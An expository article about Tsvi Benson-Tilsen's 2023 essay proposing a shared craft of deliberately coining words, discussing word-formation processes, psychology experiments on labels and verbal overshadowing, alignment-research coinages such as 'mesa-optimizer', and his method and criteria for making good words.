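# Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's proposal for a shared craft of coining words

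## The proposal and its terms

Lexicogenesis is the making of new words. People do it whenever they meet something their language has no name for, usually without planning to. In May 2023 the AI alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing under the username tsvibt, published a long essay about doing it on purpose, *The possible shared Craft of deliberate Lexicogenesis* (tsvibt, 2023), first on his blog and then on the forum LessWrong. He proposed that people who think about unfamiliar things could make better words than they do now, and could learn from one another how to do it.

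Benson-Tilsen trained as a mathematician. He joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, in June 2017, according to Foresight Institute's *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen*. He estimates that he spent about a decade on the hard part of alignment. Mother Jones (2026) reports that after seven years at the institute he concluded he was not smart enough to solve the problem, and that in late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to build a case for editing the genes of human embryos.

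Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want it to pursue. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, tsvibt describes it as designing an artificial general intelligence "that does stuff humans would want it to do". The essay on words draws its recent examples from this field, and Benson-Tilsen thinks good words for minds are especially scarce.

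Linguists also use the word "lexicogenesis." In *Metaphor, Metonymy and Lexicogenesis*, Goatly (2024) studies how new English vocabulary draws on figures of speech. Benson-Tilsen focuses instead on speakers who already have a language, find that it has no word for something they want to say, and set out to make one.

The usual name for this is "neology", and he admits that he first avoided it as a matter of taste. It sounds bad to him, and "neologism" reminds him of clunky acronyms and pointless portmanteaus. On reflection he found a better reason, which is that "neology" stresses newness, and a word is new only to some community of speakers. The first dozen or so Google Scholar results he saw for the term dealt with the social side of new words, while he is interested in what goes on in the coiner's head. He also rejects "word formation" and "morphology" because he thinks they leave out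 roots made from nothing and old words with new meanings.

He also uses his chosen term for any new piece of language, including phrases, grammatical constructions, punctuation and even sounds. This means he doesn't have to decide what counts as a word, which is difficult. For example, "apartment building" seems to be two words, but speakers give it one main stress, as they would a single word, whereas the second word in "green building" keeps its own stress.

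A morpheme is the smallest part of a language that carries meaning. "Cat" is one morpheme, while "unkindness" contains three: "un-", "kind" and "-ness". Many morphemes cannot stand alone, though speakers sometimes turn one of these into a word, as they did with "ism". Benson-Tilsen calls the stock of morphemes available to a language or a group of people its "morphemicon", and part of his plan is to enlarge it.

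A nonce word is a word or phrase that somebody improvises for one occasion. Benson-Tilsen repeats a story from the linguist Derek Bickerton about a dictionary of New Guinea pidgin, a makeshift language used between groups, which had an entry for "big box you fight him he cry", meaning a piano. Presumably the compiler had heard somebody's one-off description and mistaken it for established vocabulary. Benson-Tilsen also gives "strong agency" as an example of a nonce phrase that a researcher might improvise and then keep thinking.

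Using the term "strong agency" presupposes knowing what agency is. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, define it as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. On the account they start from, a thermostat has agency if it has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts what it does in light of that goal. But a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can also be described as having the goal of doing so, and by the same reasoning a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. An observer needs some principle for ruling out such goals as meaningless. Abel and colleagues argue that the choice of principle is arbitrary, that the other three conditions involve similar choices, and that a system therefore has agency only relative to a set of these choices. Their argument is philosophical,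 and they leave a formal proof to later work.

Other researchers use the word differently. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) lists accounts based on a first-person perspective, on independence, or on a system's ability to model its own activity. In the experiments of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), "agent" and "autonomy" are almost interchangeable, because autonomy is the only ingredient of agency that the experimenters vary. People usually look for a new word because they lack one, but here researchers already have the word and lack an agreed concept.

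### Where new words come from

Benson-Tilsen sets out about two dozen ways in which words arise, in what he jokingly calls a "definitely totally complete list". The plainest is compounding, which joins words whole, as "water" and "fall" make "waterfall". Blending joins two words and drops part of each, as when "smoke" and "fog" became "smog" and "motor hotel" became "motel". Borrowing takes a word from another language, sometimes by way of several others. "Bamboo" came into English from Kannada, a language of southern India, through Malay, Portuguese and then Dutch.

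A freed affix can start as a mistake about where a word divides and still become a usable morpheme. "Alcoholic" consists of "alcohol", from the Arabic *al-kuḥl*, and the ending "-ic", so "-holic" was not originally a unit. Speakers split the word there anyway, took "-holic" to mean "addicted to", and used it to form words like "workaholic" and "chocoholic". "Burger" came from "hamburger" in much the same way, although a Hamburger was originally a person from Hamburg.

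Giving an existing word a new meaning requires no new sounds. The computer mouse took its name from the animal, and French speakers then copied this with their own word for the animal, "souris". "Broadcast" meant scattering seed before it meant transmitting radio programs.

Invention from nothing is at the far end, as with "googol", the number written as a one followed by a hundred zeros. LibreTexts' *Creation of New Lexicon*, a linguistics textbook, describes this as possible but uncommon. Its presenter gives the example "vrang" and says it was hard to find because the other forms that came to mind already had obscure definitions. Benson-Tilsen once invented a whole set of words this way, combining nine beginnings with nine endings to name powers of ten, with exponents in steps of a tenth. In this system, five billion is "sproyp" and two thousand is "plohg". He reports that he did not find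 himself using the names.

Benson-Tilsen disclaims expertise, but his list is respectable. It covers much of the same ground as Goatly's inventory in the chapter *Metaphor and metonymy and new words*: changes of meaning, prefixes and suffixes, compounds, blends, clipped words, and conversion, in which a word changes its part of speech and keeps its form. The two men differ over what happens after a word is coined. Goatly hypothesizes that a new word becomes established according to its relevance to the needs of a culture, or of the powerful interest groups within it. If so, even a well-made word can fail to catch on.

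### What the proposal leaves out

Benson-Tilsen thinks there are already plenty of words. He wants new ones only where somebody has an idea that matters to their thinking and no clear, handy way to express it. He therefore excludes words coined for their own sake and the practice of recombining ideas and then naming the results. He also excludes art, such as "Jabberwocky", and wordplay, though he concedes that making up words is fun. He is less sympathetic to advertising coinages, and his example is "satisfectellent", from a Snickers campaign.

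The proposal also doesn't cover whole constructed languages. Their makers can choose everything, from the sounds to the grammar, and some have tried to build languages free of ambiguity, hoping to improve thought. Benson-Tilsen thinks such experiments might help explain how natural language works. But people think in natural language, and nobody yet fully understands it, so he would rather add to it piece by piece than replace it.

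The last exclusion concerns words that people already have. The prefix "un-" negates a quality in "unhappy" and reverses an action in "untie", and a lover of precision might want to keep the first use and abolish the second. Benson-Tilsen thinks this would be impossible and also a bad idea. His essay is about carrying ideas that the language could not easily carry before, and he leaves existing meanings alone. (His companion essay, "A hermeneutic net for agency", does take up the revision of concepts that already have names.)

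### Coinages in alignment research

Most of the alignment researchers Benson-Tilsen knows of invent terms for the concepts they work with. His examples include "infrabayesian", the prefix "mesa-" (as in "mesa-optimizer"), several abbreviations ending in "DT" for rival decision theories, and "ELK", which stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

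That prefix has an unusually well-documented history in the field. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced "mesa-optimization" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* and called it a neologism in their abstract. Training a neural network is a kind of search, in which an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters until the network scores well on some objective. The term describes the case where the trained network itself searches possible plans for those that score well on an objective of its own. One optimizer has then produced another, and their objectives may differ. Suppose programmers train an agent to reach the door in a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. The agent may learn to look for doors, or it may learn to look for red things. Its training scores will be the same either way, and the difference will show only when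 it meets a blue door.

The inner system already had a name, "optimization daemon". Hubinger and colleagues said they hoped to replace it because they considered it potentially misleading. It came out of discussions of humans and evolution and had anthropomorphic connotations. They took "mesa", which they say is Greek for "below", from an earlier proposal for an opposite to "meta". A meta-optimizer works one level above the ordinary training process, and a mesa-optimizer works one level below it.

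The same prefix appears in "mesa-objective", the term for what the inner system pursues. The "base objective" is what training rewards. "Inner alignment" is the problem of closing the gap between these two objectives, and "outer alignment" is the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intended. The paper includes a glossary at the end.

Benson-Tilsen takes all this coining as a sign of need. People go to the trouble of making words, mostly on their own, so he infers that they would do it more, and to more benefit, if it were easier. The history of "mesa-" supports him in part, since it involved researchers who thought a bad term was doing harm and cared enough to replace it. But Hubinger and colleagues found a usable prefix in the existing literature and built a family of terms on it without any craft of lexicogenesis to guide them. One would expect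 frequent coining whether researchers badly needed help with words or were managing quite well.

Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, have made a related complaint. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that humans and machines have different concepts, and conclude that understanding a model is partly a problem of communication. They want new words for human concepts that people would teach to machines, and for machine concepts that people would have to learn. As a proof of concept, they made one new word that controls the length of a language model's responses and another that yields more varied ones. Their work independently supports the idea that the existing vocabulary falls short. It is weaker evidence about whether people will adopt a coinage, because a researcher can train a model to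 respond to a word but has to persuade colleagues to use it.

### Three claims

Benson-Tilsen opens his essay by claiming that words are good, that making more good ones is good, and that it would be better still to become faster and more skilled at making them, perhaps by working together. Evidence for one of these three claims may not support another.

- New words help people think new thoughts.
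- Making good words is a skill that a person can improve.
- People can share that skill and add to it over time.

Even if new words help people think, there may be little to practise, because good words might turn up naturally when somebody needs one, or by luck. And even if practice helps, a person might develop a good ear for words over the years and have nothing to teach anyone else beyond the advice to spend years at it.

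People can also pool their efforts without having a craft. Somebody who knows Greek can supply a root to somebody who doesn't, and neither may get any better at making words. Benson-Tilsen imagines a critic who accuses him of defending the modest idea of shared effort when challenged and then going back to the ambitious idea of a shared craft. He replies, "Fair enough," and grants that the point about effort is the more solid of the two. Asked how there could be a shared craft of something as individual as a creative act, he answers that maybe there can't be, but he would like to see what happens if people try.

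Benson-Tilsen calls the essay speculative and says that it emphasizes a vision he finds exciting. He is not a linguist and expects to have made errors. He speaks only English and warns that his account will miss huge regions of what languages can do. Above these disclaimers he quotes Goethe's remark that whoever knows no foreign languages knows nothing of his own.

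## Why new words might help people think

Benson-Tilsen thinks people can't tell whether English has enough words by listing twenty ideas they find useful and checking whether each has a word or short phrase. Almost all of them will, because people recall ideas they have words for much more easily than ideas they don't. He calls this survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that remain. If ideas without words tend to be forgotten, a vocabulary will look complete to the people who use it even if it lacks many useful words.

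He notes that people often say there isn't a good word for something and then move on, and he believes that whatever they had in mind is lost. He quotes the science fiction writer Larry Niven, who wondered whether some crucial thoughts are unthinkable in English, or in any human language.

This argument shows only that a quick survey of one's own ideas can't prove one's vocabulary adequate. The survey would come out the same way if hardly any ideas had been lost, so the argument doesn't show that the vocabulary is inadequate. To support his claim that there is "gold" among the forgotten ideas, Benson-Tilsen needs some reason to think that words affect what people notice and remember.

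His main illustration is a photograph of a leaf. He describes it as a layman would, as curled and dark green with red veins. A trained botanist would report "supervolute vernation and leaf blades with scalariform secondary venation". Vernation is the arrangement of a young leaf as it emerges. In supervolute vernation, one edge of the blade curls inward and the other curls around it, forming a spiral. Secondary veins branch off the central vein, and they are scalariform if they run parallel and evenly spaced, like the rungs of a ladder.

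The botanist notices two facts that the layman misses, and both could help to tell one species from another. But a few sentences of fairly ordinary English were enough to explain those facts, so the technical terms didn't make it possible to say anything new. They may instead remind the botanist to check how the leaf rolls and how the veins run. But a botanist has also spent years looking at plants, often with a teacher pointing out what matters, so we can't tell from this example how much of the difference is due to the words and how much to the training.

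### Names, notes and subroutines

Benson-Tilsen is most interested in what happens during a good spell of hard thinking, which may last minutes or hours. Old questions reopen, and two problems turn out to have the same structure. Ideas arrive faster than anyone can follow them up, and he thinks most of them disappear. The loss is worst with abstract subjects, because someone thinking about a physical object can always look at it again. If the thinker names a few of the ideas, the names will still be there at the next session, and the ideas can keep developing.

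A paragraph can preserve an idea without a new word, so Benson-Tilsen needs to show that a name does something more. His comparison with computer programming suggests that a name also makes an idea easier to use. Early programmers relied heavily on the "goto" statement, which makes the computer jump to another line of the program. The result was "spaghetti code", in which it was hard to tell where one piece of work ended and another began. Programmers later learned to divide their programs into subroutines, which are named blocks of instructions. Once a programmer has written one called "sort_names", a single line elsewhere in the program can run it, and the programmer can stop thinking about how the sorting works. Similarly, someone with a word for a complicated idea can use it inside a sentence about something else, which is hard to do with a paragraph.

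However, a computer will run the subroutine just as well if it is named "x7". Most of the benefit comes from marking off the right block of instructions. If thinking is like this, the useful step is deciding what belongs together, and a phrase improvised for the occasion might work nearly as well as a carefully made word. In Benson-Tilsen's own experience, though, shoddy improvised phrases confuse listeners, are hard to remember, and don't bring the original questions back to mind.

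Duncan Sabien, another writer on LessWrong, had made a related case a few months earlier, and Benson-Tilsen quotes its five claims. The title of Sabien (2023), *Sapir-Whorf for Rationalists*, refers to the hypothesis that the structure of a language determines, or at least influences, how its speakers perceive and sort their experience. Sabien's claims are as follows:

- People who notice a new distinction naturally make a term for it.
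- People who learn the term often become able to make the distinction, though this can take practice.
- The two effects build on each other within a group. If three people each discover a distinction and teach it to the other two, everybody ends up with three, at a cost of something like one and a half discoveries each.
- Distinctions that a language doesn't track will be lost. Sabien's example is the difference between whispers, murmurs, mumbles and mutters.
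- Making new distinctions explicit is one of the most productive ways to improve human reasoning.

Sabien's most detailed evidence comes from Nonviolent Communication, a method of speaking that rules out sentences like "You betrayed me" because they mix a feeling with a story about what caused it. The speaker has to say what they remember happening and what they felt. Sabien practised this for four or five hours over a couple of weeks. It felt clumsy at first, but later "You betrayed me" began to sound not quite true. This is one person's recollection. It also gives Benson-Tilsen only indirect support, because the method forbids certain expressions, while he wants to add new words without banning old ones.

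### Experiments with labels

Psychologists have tested something close to Sabien's second claim. In 2007 Lupyan, Rakison and McClelland studied whether a name helps people learn a category even when it gives them no extra information. *Replication of 'Language is not Just for Talking'* (Kaicher, 2025) describes their second experiment. Seventy-five American students imagined exploring another planet, where they met 16 aliens of two kinds. One kind had flatter bases and a subtle ridge on the head, and the other had rounder bases and smoother heads. On each trial the student saw one alien and pressed a key to approach it or move away. A bell or buzzer then signalled whether the choice was right.

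Next, some students saw a nonsense word, "leebish" or "grecious", and others heard it. A third group watched the alien move up or down to show which side of the planet it lived on. The fourth group got nothing further. Over nine blocks of 16 trials, the two groups with labels learned the categories faster than the two without. All the students had the same practice and feedback, so this result, unlike the botanist example, isn't explained by training. The alien's movement was as informative as the label but didn't help as much.

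Other researchers have had mixed results with the experiment. Werner, in *The facilitating effect of redundant linguistic labels on concept formation*, used two kinds of fish, named "Libach" and "Wonter". The group that saw the names learned faster and better, and was still ahead a day later. Werner's conference abstract gives no sample sizes.

Kaicher repeated the alien experiment online with 76 adults aged 22 to 78, and no group learned faster than the others (F = 0.24, p = 1.0). Kaicher calls the result a partial replication because the groups did differ in overall accuracy. People who heard the labels got about 8.5 percentage points more trials right than people who read them, but neither group differed reliably from people who had no labels. Kaicher analyzed each person's nine block scores as if they came from nine separate people. This exaggerates how certain the differences between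 groups are, so the gap between hearing and reading deserves little weight. It also makes differences in learning speed harder to detect, though the measured difference was so small that a better test would probably have missed it too. *Are Redundant Labels Helpful during Category Learning?* (Kaicher, Markman and Gwilliams, 2026) also reports an online failure to replicate. The two reports may well describe the same participants, so it seems safest to count them as one failure.

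*Linguistic Overhypotheses in Category Learning* may explain the mixed record. It presents a computational model in which a label changes what a learner expects a category to be like. If people expect things with the same name to have the same shape, a label will speed up learning when the categories depend on shape and slow it down when they depend on texture.

Even if the effect is reliable, the experiments differ a lot from research. In the alien task, the experimenters had already sorted the aliens into two groups, and a bell told the students when they answered correctly. A researcher who coins a term for a new phenomenon has to guess where the boundaries lie, and may not find out for years whether the guess was good, whereas the alien task took 144 trials and Werner's follow-up came after one day. If labels do help, they help people learn a distinction that someone else has already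 made. That fits Sabien's claim about teaching better than it fits Benson-Tilsen's hopes for discovery.

### When words get in the way

Words can also make people worse at a task. Lupyan reports in *Some Past and Present Projects*, a summary of his research, that calling a chair "chair" makes it harder for people to remember whether they have seen that particular chair before.

The best-known result of this sort is verbal overshadowing, which Schooler and Engstler-Schooler first documented in *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories* (1990). Volunteers watched a video of a simulated bank robbery. Some then described the robber, while others listed American states and their capitals. When everyone tried to pick the robber out of a line-up, those who had described him did 25% worse.

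Later studies suggested a smaller effect, and a few found none. *Why do words hurt* cites a 2001 meta-analysis that found a small correlation of 0.12. The same review lists studies that found overshadowing in memory for colours, music and voices. In 2014 many laboratories repeated the robbery experiment using a common plan. This was the first project in a new programme of joint replications, according to Medical Xpress' *New insights into eyewitness memory from groundbreaking replication initiative* (2014). The *Registered Replication Report* (2014) found that volunteers who described the robber straight after the video were 4% less likely to pick him out than the control group. Those who waited 20 minutes before describing him were 16% less likely. Schooler, in *Turning the Lens of Science on Itself* (2014), took this as "unequivocal support" for the effect.

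Because the robber was in every line-up, the experiments don't show whether describing him damaged people's memories or only made them more reluctant to choose anybody. Benson-Tilsen wants people to make words quickly, in the middle of thinking, so it would help his case if early descriptions did less harm. The effect was larger for volunteers who described the robber later, but they had an older memory to describe and also faced the line-up sooner afterwards. Either difference could explain the larger effect.

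Benson-Tilsen accepts that overshadowing happens, and finds that putting his own incomplete thoughts into words often makes them clumsier and more trite. But he blames the words he already has. An old word has a history, and using it makes you seem to know what you need to know already. A new word gives less of that impression. So he expects people who can coin words quickly and precisely to suffer less from overshadowing. He also advises against naming muddled ideas, and would rather people stayed with concrete examples until they had a sentence they needed the word for.

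The robbery experiments don't test this reply, because the volunteers described a face in ordinary English and didn't coin any words. Comments on Sabien's essay provide some informal evidence against it. One commenter wrote that once somebody has named a phenomenon, it is much harder to examine it without assuming the term. Another had read a forum post about "open" and "active" curiosity, found the distinction a poor fit, and then couldn't think about curiosity in any other way for about a month. In both cases a recent distinction caused trouble for its readers, so a coiner might avoid overshadowing and still cause it in other people.

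### Are there already enough words?

Benson-Tilsen ends his essay with a long list of objections. One is that English already has a word for everything anyone would want to name. He calls this a crux, meaning that his view of the whole project depends on whether it is true. He thinks it is partly true but mostly false, and that to the extent it is true, people need better ways to find existing words. He once wanted a term for the set of all possible worlds, and a day later realized he could say "worldspace", which other people were already using. A related objection is that there are too many words to learn. He replies that a good word saves effort by compressing what people need to think about, and that speakers don't have to use the others.

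Some critics object that good science may come with new vocabulary only because scientists have to name what they discover. On this view, the real work is doing experiments and wrestling with ideas, and someone who starts with the vocabulary is imitating the surface of science. Benson-Tilsen says this is "clearly somewhat true" of fields where the main job is pipetting or looking through a microscope, but that even this work depends on concepts, and some of the most important problems need new ones. He accepts that the hard part might be the ideas rather than the words, but he thinks the two are related.

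This is a large concession, because Sabien's first claim, that new distinctions naturally produce new terms, is what the critics would expect if ideas came first and words followed. Benson-Tilsen does offer a reason why the difficulty of coining words might still hold ideas back. People avoid mental effort, so they put off forming a new concept while an old one will more or less do. If coining a word were easier, they might form the concept sooner. This is plausible, but he has no evidence of how often it happens.

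A third objection comes from linguistics. Speakers of polysynthetic languages routinely build long words out of many morphemes, and a single word can mean as much as an English sentence. If a richer morphemicon made people better at thinking, these speakers should be much better than others at difficult thinking. Benson-Tilsen doesn't predict that they are. He imagines that their morphemes are no better suited to abstract subjects than those of other languages, and that the speakers are no quicker to invent new ones. If he is wrong about both, he says he would expect them to think better, other things being equal. He deserves credit for committing to a prediction, but he is guessing about the languages, and other things are never equal between whole populations of speakers. The objection also doesn't affect part of his case, since a particular word could help a particular researcher even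 if the general stock of morphemes made no difference.

### Reusing old words

The most practical alternative to coining a word is to adapt an existing one. Benson-Tilsen returned to this option in a short essay of November 2025, where he grants that reuse is easier and usually gets the point across, though perhaps with a few extra syllables each time. Mathematicians successfully reuse common nouns like "sheaf" and "universe" because the context makes it obvious that they mean something technical. He thinks philosophers, who need good new words more than most people, are often bad at making them.

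Benson-Tilsen argues that unsuitable words save effort at first but "make you think mistakenly in the long run". He calls the general habit of taking whichever method gives a decent result for the least effort, and forgetting that a harder one could give a better result, "the Ease Disease". He compares it to copying another climber's moves up a boulder, which gets you to the top but doesn't teach you to find a route yourself. In the 2023 essay he made a similar comparison with badly written code, which gets harder to replace as programmers build more on top of it.

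Xu, Kemp and colleagues (2024), in *Word reuse and combination support efficient communication of emerging concepts*, give a more favourable picture of old words. They studied new meanings for existing words, such as "dish" for an antenna, and compounds, such as "birthday card". Their data from the past century included 518 reused words and 2,828 compounds in English, and about a thousand items each in French and Finnish.

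They imagined a speaker using the new expression to a listener who has never met it. The listener has to guess the meaning from what the words already mean, and in the model a concept becomes less probable the further it lies from those meanings. Information loss measures how badly the guess goes. If the listener gives the intended concept a probability of one half, the loss is one bit, and if the probability is one eighth, the loss is three bits. The speaker's effort is the length of the expression in letters. The total cost is then

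cost = information loss + β × length,

where β sets how much brevity matters. A short, vague word saves effort and loses information, while a long compound does the reverse.

The expressions people adopted did better on this trade-off than near-synonyms, and much better than random words and combinations. They still fell short of the best the model could find, and some did no better than random ones. Literal expressions tended to do better than figurative ones. For example, "birthday card" did well and "dish" did badly. This may be partly an artefact, because Xu and colleagues took their meanings from dictionary definitions, and a definition of a computer mouse doesn't mention that it looks like the animal.

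So reuse seems to be a good way of telling somebody about a new thing. But the study also has a survivorship problem, since it includes only expressions that caught on. It leaves out borrowed words and words made from nothing, so it doesn't show whether a new word would have worked better. And it measures a single exchange, in which the speaker already knows what they mean. Benson-Tilsen worries about people who don't yet know what they mean, and who may spend years reasoning with a word that suggests the wrong thing. To support this, he would need cases where a reused word led researchers into a mistake that a new one would have prevented. The replacement of "optimization daemon" by "mesa-optimizer" is close to such a case, but Hubinger and colleagues called the old term only potentially misleading.

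## How a word is made, alone and with others

Benson-Tilsen's method for making a word starts with a sentence that needs one. The coiner writes the sentence down and puts a placeholder where the missing word should go, either a provisional word or a description in square brackets. The sentence then shows what the new word has to do. If the sentence works just as well in ordinary English, there is no reason to coin a word.

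Next, the coiner collects examples of the idea, along with counterexamples, borderline cases and extreme cases, and writes more sentences that use it. The idea may turn out to be something familiar plus a few details that don't deserve a word of their own. If the idea still seems to deserve a word, the coiner looks for an existing one, perhaps by checking the synonyms of a word that nearly fits or asking who else has probably had to talk about the same thing.

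If nothing turns up, the coiner tries to compress the idea into a phrase of a few short words. The phrase may be good enough to keep. If it isn't, a morpheme from another language may express part of it more briefly. "Together" has three syllables, while Latin "con-" and Greek "syn-" have one each.

Benson-Tilsen demonstrates this with an example he says is fictional, in which English has no word for making something come closer by pulling on it. "Pull toward" is a decent start, but it's a bit long, and other words can come between its two halves, as in "The magnet pulls the nail toward it." Latin "ad-" means "toward", and "tract" means roughly "pull", as in "contract", to pull together. Joining them gives "adtract", which is awkward to say, so it becomes "attract". The example makes the steps easy to follow, but he knew the answer before he started. A new idea would have several possible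 phrases, and several morphemes for each part of them.

He therefore recommends writing down at least five candidates, which can be bad or silly. If they are all alike, he suggests working out what they have in common and trying something different. His list of the ways words arise can also serve as a list of things to try. For example, someone who can't name a quality might be able to name its opposite and add "un-". To name an enzyme that breaks down lactose, they can borrow the ending of "diastase", another enzyme, and get "lactase".

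The coiner then tests the candidates, partly by feel. Benson-Tilsen takes this test from Focusing, a technique for attending to a vague inner sense of something. The coiner holds the idea steadily in mind, says the word, and notices whether the two fit or clash. A clash may suggest what a better word would need. The coiner then tries again, perhaps after leaving the problem alone for a while. Benson-Tilsen thinks people get good at coining words much as they get good at chess, by doing it.

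### Eighteen criteria

The other test is a list of 18 criteria for a good word. Benson-Tilsen warns that they overlap, conflict and demand too much, and says a word needn't meet them all. They fall into five groups according to what they protect:

- Need. The coiner has something to say ("motivated"), and the word makes a particular sentence better ("sentenceworthy").
- Clarity. People in the same conversation have a shared use for the word ("communal"), remember it ("memorable") and don't confuse it with other words ("distinguished"). It marks a real division in the world ("joint-carving") and carries one coherent idea ("well-factored"), unlike a bottle opener welded to gardening shears. Its form hints at its meaning ("self-documenting"), and hearing it brings the idea back to somebody who already knows it ("reevocative").
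- Sound. The word is easy to say ("euphonious"), pleasing overall ("aesthetic") and short.
- Reuse. People can build other expressions from it ("productive") and use it as a part of longer words ("morphemizable"), and it makes good use of parts the language already has ("quilted"). It is also long, which leaves the few short forms free for ideas that deserve them more.
- Durability. The word stays useful after people understand the thing better ("graceful obsolescence"), and its meaning doesn't drift ("anchored").

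Benson-Tilsen deliberately put both "short" and "long" on the list. A short word saves effort every time somebody says it, but it also makes the idea seem more general or better established than it may be. Xu and colleagues gave brevity an explicit weight in their model of new expressions, while Benson-Tilsen leaves the balance between short and long to taste.

A descriptive word can also go out of date sooner. "Vitamin" combines "vita" and "amine" to describe a vital substance containing an amine group, but most vitamins have no such group. "Hippocampus" refers to a seahorse, and the name is still accurate because that part of the brain looks like one. But a newcomer can't learn anything about memory from the name, and Benson-Tilsen suggests a modern name might mention it.

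In AI the danger is greater, because a name can describe something that isn't there. The alignment researcher who writes as turntrout repeats an old complaint about programmers who called pieces of code "understand" or "goal". Such names describe what the programmer hopes the code does, and make it easy to believe that it does. Someone coining words about minds could make the same mistake by following the "self-documenting" criterion too eagerly.

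A coiner can't ensure that a word stays "anchored", because that depends on everyone else. Benson-Tilsen gives the example of "AI safety", which he says has lost its original meaning of keeping AI from killing everyone.

### Some coinages and how they fared

Suppose Alice proposes something, Bob disagrees and proposes something else, and Carol rejects both ideas but moves away from Alice's in roughly the same direction as Bob. To describe this, Benson-Tilsen considered saying that Bob's and Carol's positions "have acute angle" with Alice's, then that they have a "shared component", and then, more briefly, that they "codiverge".

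The geometry is simple. Let Z be Alice's position, X Bob's and Y Carol's, and treat each as a point on a plane. X and Y codiverge from Z if the angle between the line from Z to X and the line from Z to Y is less than 90 degrees. This is true exactly when the dot product is positive:

(X − Z) · (Y − Z) > 0

The dot product is the product of the two horizontal distances from Z plus the product of the two vertical distances. If Alice is at (0, 0), Bob at (2, 1) and Carol at (1, 3), the dot product is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5, so Bob and Carol codiverge, at an angle of 45 degrees. If Carol is at (−1, 1) instead, the dot product is 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −1. The angle is then about 108 degrees, and they don't codiverge.

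Opinions don't come with coordinates, and whether two people codiverge can depend on the coordinates chosen. In the second case, changing the units on the vertical axis so that every vertical number doubles puts Bob at (2, 2) and Carol at (−1, 2). The dot product is then −2 + 4 = 2, so they now codiverge, though neither has changed their mind. The word therefore has an exact meaning in geometry but only a loose one in an argument. It is also slightly misleading, because "diverge" often describes two things moving apart, while Bob and Carol moved partly together.

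Benson-Tilsen found some words with help from ChatGPT. He wanted a word for the thing that is to a valley as a foothill is to a mountain, and with a little prodding ChatGPT suggested "rimdale", which he likes. He also wanted to replace the phrase "tools for thinking". ChatGPT eventually offered the Greek verb "paratithemi", and he noticed that it shares a root with the verb behind "synthesis". From this he made "parathesizer", a thing that puts things beside each other. After he reworded another request several times, ChatGPT suggested "upspark", which he uses throughout the essay for an idea that flies off during hard thinking and is easily lost.

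Benson-Tilsen coined "hookwave" himself for a certain shape of wave, and the word appears as a heading on his blog in tsvibt (2023). He is less happy with "possibilizing" and "actualizing", which he coined as a contrasting pair. He finds "possibilizing" clumsy and "actualizing" overused, and he admits that the idea behind them wasn't very clear.

His clearest failure is a set of 1,001 names for powers of ten from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 10⁵⁰, such as "sproyp" for five billion, which went unused. The names were short and followed a regular plan, so they did well on some of his criteria, but "five billion" already worked well. The failure supports his advice to start with a sentence. His successes are harder to judge, because the evidence for them is mostly his own report that he liked the words.

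### Are improvised phrases enough?

One objection is that nobody needs a method. A thinker who lacks a word can improvise a nonce phrase like "good manifold", keep thinking, and find something better later if necessary. Benson-Tilsen says this might be right but fits only some of his experience. Often he wants a word and must either work hard to find a good one or do without.

In his own method, he grants much of this objection. The description in square brackets is a nonce phrase, and he tells people to work like programmers, who first write a rough version that works and tidy it up only when they find themselves repeating it. So he and his critics both start with an improvised phrase but disagree about how often it needs replacing, and he gives no count.

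Lorxus's LessWrong post *seven ish words from my thought language* is a small test case. It describes seven wanted words using bracketed phrases, and in it Lorxus thanks Benson-Tilsen, among others, for encouragement and feedback. "[Word-clogged]" means silent because you have too many things to say and can say only one. "[Whichth?]" is used to ask for a position in an order, so the answer might be "third". "[Least-victory]" is an outcome that only just counts as a success.

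Readers proposed existing words. One would say "gridlocked" for the first and rely on context. Another offered "velleity", a desire too slight to act on, as a relative of "[least-victory]", though the two seem very different in meaning. Someone suggested that Ukrainian and Russian already had words for "[whichth?]", but someone else replied that the Russian one mostly means "which". One commenter observed that with the right listeners you can say the whole bracketed phrase and get the same effect.

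Another reader, with decades of professional experience, reported the opposite problem. This person thinks in phrases such as "[error-masking-retry-system]" and can put many of them into ordinary words, but newer colleagues need something like an entire essay to form the same idea. A single coined word wouldn't remove the need for the essay, and could save time only once they had understood the idea.

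### What a group could add

That exchange gives some idea of what Benson-Tilsen wants people to do together. He proposes a shared space for requests for words, where people could see who else lacks the same one. He lists several requests of his own, including an abbreviation for "as a counterexample" to go with "e.g.", and links to more than twenty times the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked for a word. Overlapping requests would give people more examples to work from and might justify the effort of designing a new morpheme, which could then appear in many words.

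A group would also know more languages than any one member. A speaker of a polysynthetic language might know useful kinds of affix that English lacks. English speakers could copy these or model new ones on them, and Benson-Tilsen imagines affixes for "origin", "equilibrium" and "derivative". Members could also revive dead English morphemes, like the "-fer" in "refer", "defer" and "infer".

He would like somebody to compile a morphemicon, searchable by meaning, with a morpheme for every meaning that any language can express in a single morpheme. He has a partial prototype of a related tool, "radix", which uses Wiktionary to trace families of related words. He also wants people to record their attempts at coining words, including the idea, the words they considered, why each was good or bad, and what worked. A craft would seem to need these records most, because a beginner can't learn from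 a list of successful words which approaches usually fail.

A coiner can now get from a chatbot much of the knowledge of languages that Benson-Tilsen hoped to get from other people. He was already using ChatGPT as an index to Greek in 2023, and suggested using a language model to search the morphemicon. But a chatbot is a poor substitute for colleagues who have the same problem and will have to use the word.

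There is little public trace of his attempt to start such a group. He first invited readers to a group on the chat service Zulip. The copy of the essay he had online in May 2024 still included that invitation, and a later note directs readers instead to a server on Discord, another chat service. The essay doesn't credit any word to either group.

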